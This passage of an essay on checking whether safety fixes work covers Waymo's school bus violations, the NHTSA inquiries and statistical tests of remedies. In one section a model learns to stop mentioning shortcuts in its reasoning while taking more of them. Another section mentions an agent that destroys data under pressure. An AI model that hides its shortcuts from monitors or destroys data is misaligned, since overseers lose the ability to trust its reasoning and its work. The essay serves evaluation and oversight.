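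The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. This would have removed the trigger and prevented nearly all violations, whatever caused them. Waymo refused, believing its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That was five more in about eight weeks, compared with the 12 expected at the old rate, but schools were closed for part of that time. If they were open for only five of the eight weeks, the old rate would have produced about 7.5 violations, and chance alone would give five or fewer about a quarter of the time. The Austin figures therefore show that violations continued,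 but not whether they became rarer.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings on a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. The November update may have worked exactly as Waymo intended and still not prevented this, because it addressed only one of the ways a car could end up passing a bus. Waymo understood the mechanism of the original failure, but that could not prevent a violation caused by an assistant's wrong answer.

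NHTSA has opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished the update, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That doesn't by itself show that the update failed, because the period after it was also much longer. If there were 40 incidents in the nine weeks before 17 November and 60 in the next 40 weeks, most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.5.

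A proper comparison would need the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for each vehicle. The public still can't calculate a rate, because the agency's filing keeps even the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

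NHTSA opened a similar inquiry into Tesla in April 2024. Four months earlier, Tesla had recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. It sent the cars an update with more warnings. The agency was concerned about crashes in cars that already had the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. A remedy can fail even when the diagnosis is right, because some people don't use it.

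### A remedy that moved the symptom

Training can remove the visible part of a failure and leave the rest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes such a case. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

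A developer who looked for shortcuts only in the written reasoning would have reported a large improvement. The penalty acted on what the model wrote, so it taught the model to mention shortcuts less, not necessarily to take fewer of them. To tell the difference, a developer needs a way to detect shortcuts that the model doesn't mention. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

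The penalty also damages evidence that investigators will want later. The post on misalignment warning shots argues that investigators need written reasoning mainly to form hypotheses. Even a monitor that answered yes-or-no questions perfectly would not replace it, because somebody would still have to think of the right question. Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that losing this evidence would seriously hinder investigations but not prevent them, since older Claude models could often guess a published cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Those cases were well chosen, though, and the cause would be harder to guess if an agent had worked for hours before it failed.

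### Showing that a fix worked

Re-running the original incident is a necessary but weak check on a fix, because the developer may have fitted the fix to that transcript. The transcript is also a test only because one version of the model failed in it, which is partly why newer Claude models looked better on transcripts of an older model's failures.

A developer therefore needs new cases, written by someone who didn't design the fix. For the invoice agent, these should include other kinds of pressure, such as an outage or an angry customer, and other ways to lose data, such as overwriting it. Both the old and new versions should be tested on them. If the old version never fails, the tests can't detect the problem, so a perfect score for the new version isn't evidence that the fix works. Suppose the old version destroys data in 12 of 200 new cases and the new version in 1. The difference is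 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 9. The developer should also count the jobs each version finishes, because an agent that refused to use any database would pass all these tests.

Test cases can't include everything that happens in use, so the developer also needs a comparison group after release. The cleanest way to get one is to choose at random which customers get the fix first. Waymo updated its fleet in stages, so for twelve days it had both updated and older cars on the road. But at 1.5 violations a week, Austin would have recorded only two or three in that time, far too few to compare the two groups. Keeping some cars on the old software for several months would have given a clearer answer, but it would have put children at risk.

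When a company can't justify withholding a fix, it can compare the results with a group that the fix could not have affected. Austin has cameras on all 519 school buses, which record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by drivers of every kind. If violations by Waymo cars fell while violations by everyone else stayed the same, neither school holidays nor changes to the cameras could explain the fall. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. That comparison helps judge whether the cars are safer than people, but it can't show whether the update worked.

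The last check is to keep counting failures after the fix. The rule of three also applies to time, so if there are none in t weeks, the upper 95% confidence limit for the rate is about 3/t a week, provided the cars meet as many buses as before. Two weeks without a violation in Austin would be just enough to rule out the old rate of 1.5 a week, and it would take 20 such weeks to show that the rate had fallen by 90%.

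Waymo may have reached that point. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has received no citation related to a school bus since March 2026, which is about 20 weeks of school, excluding the summer holidays. If that is true, something has probably improved, but the November update can't fully explain a change that came months later. Citations are also a poor measure of violations, because they depend on someone deciding to issue them. It would be better to count every stopped school bus that a Waymo car passes, whatever the reason, because a count limited to the fault that Waymo repaired would leave out the violation of 12 January.
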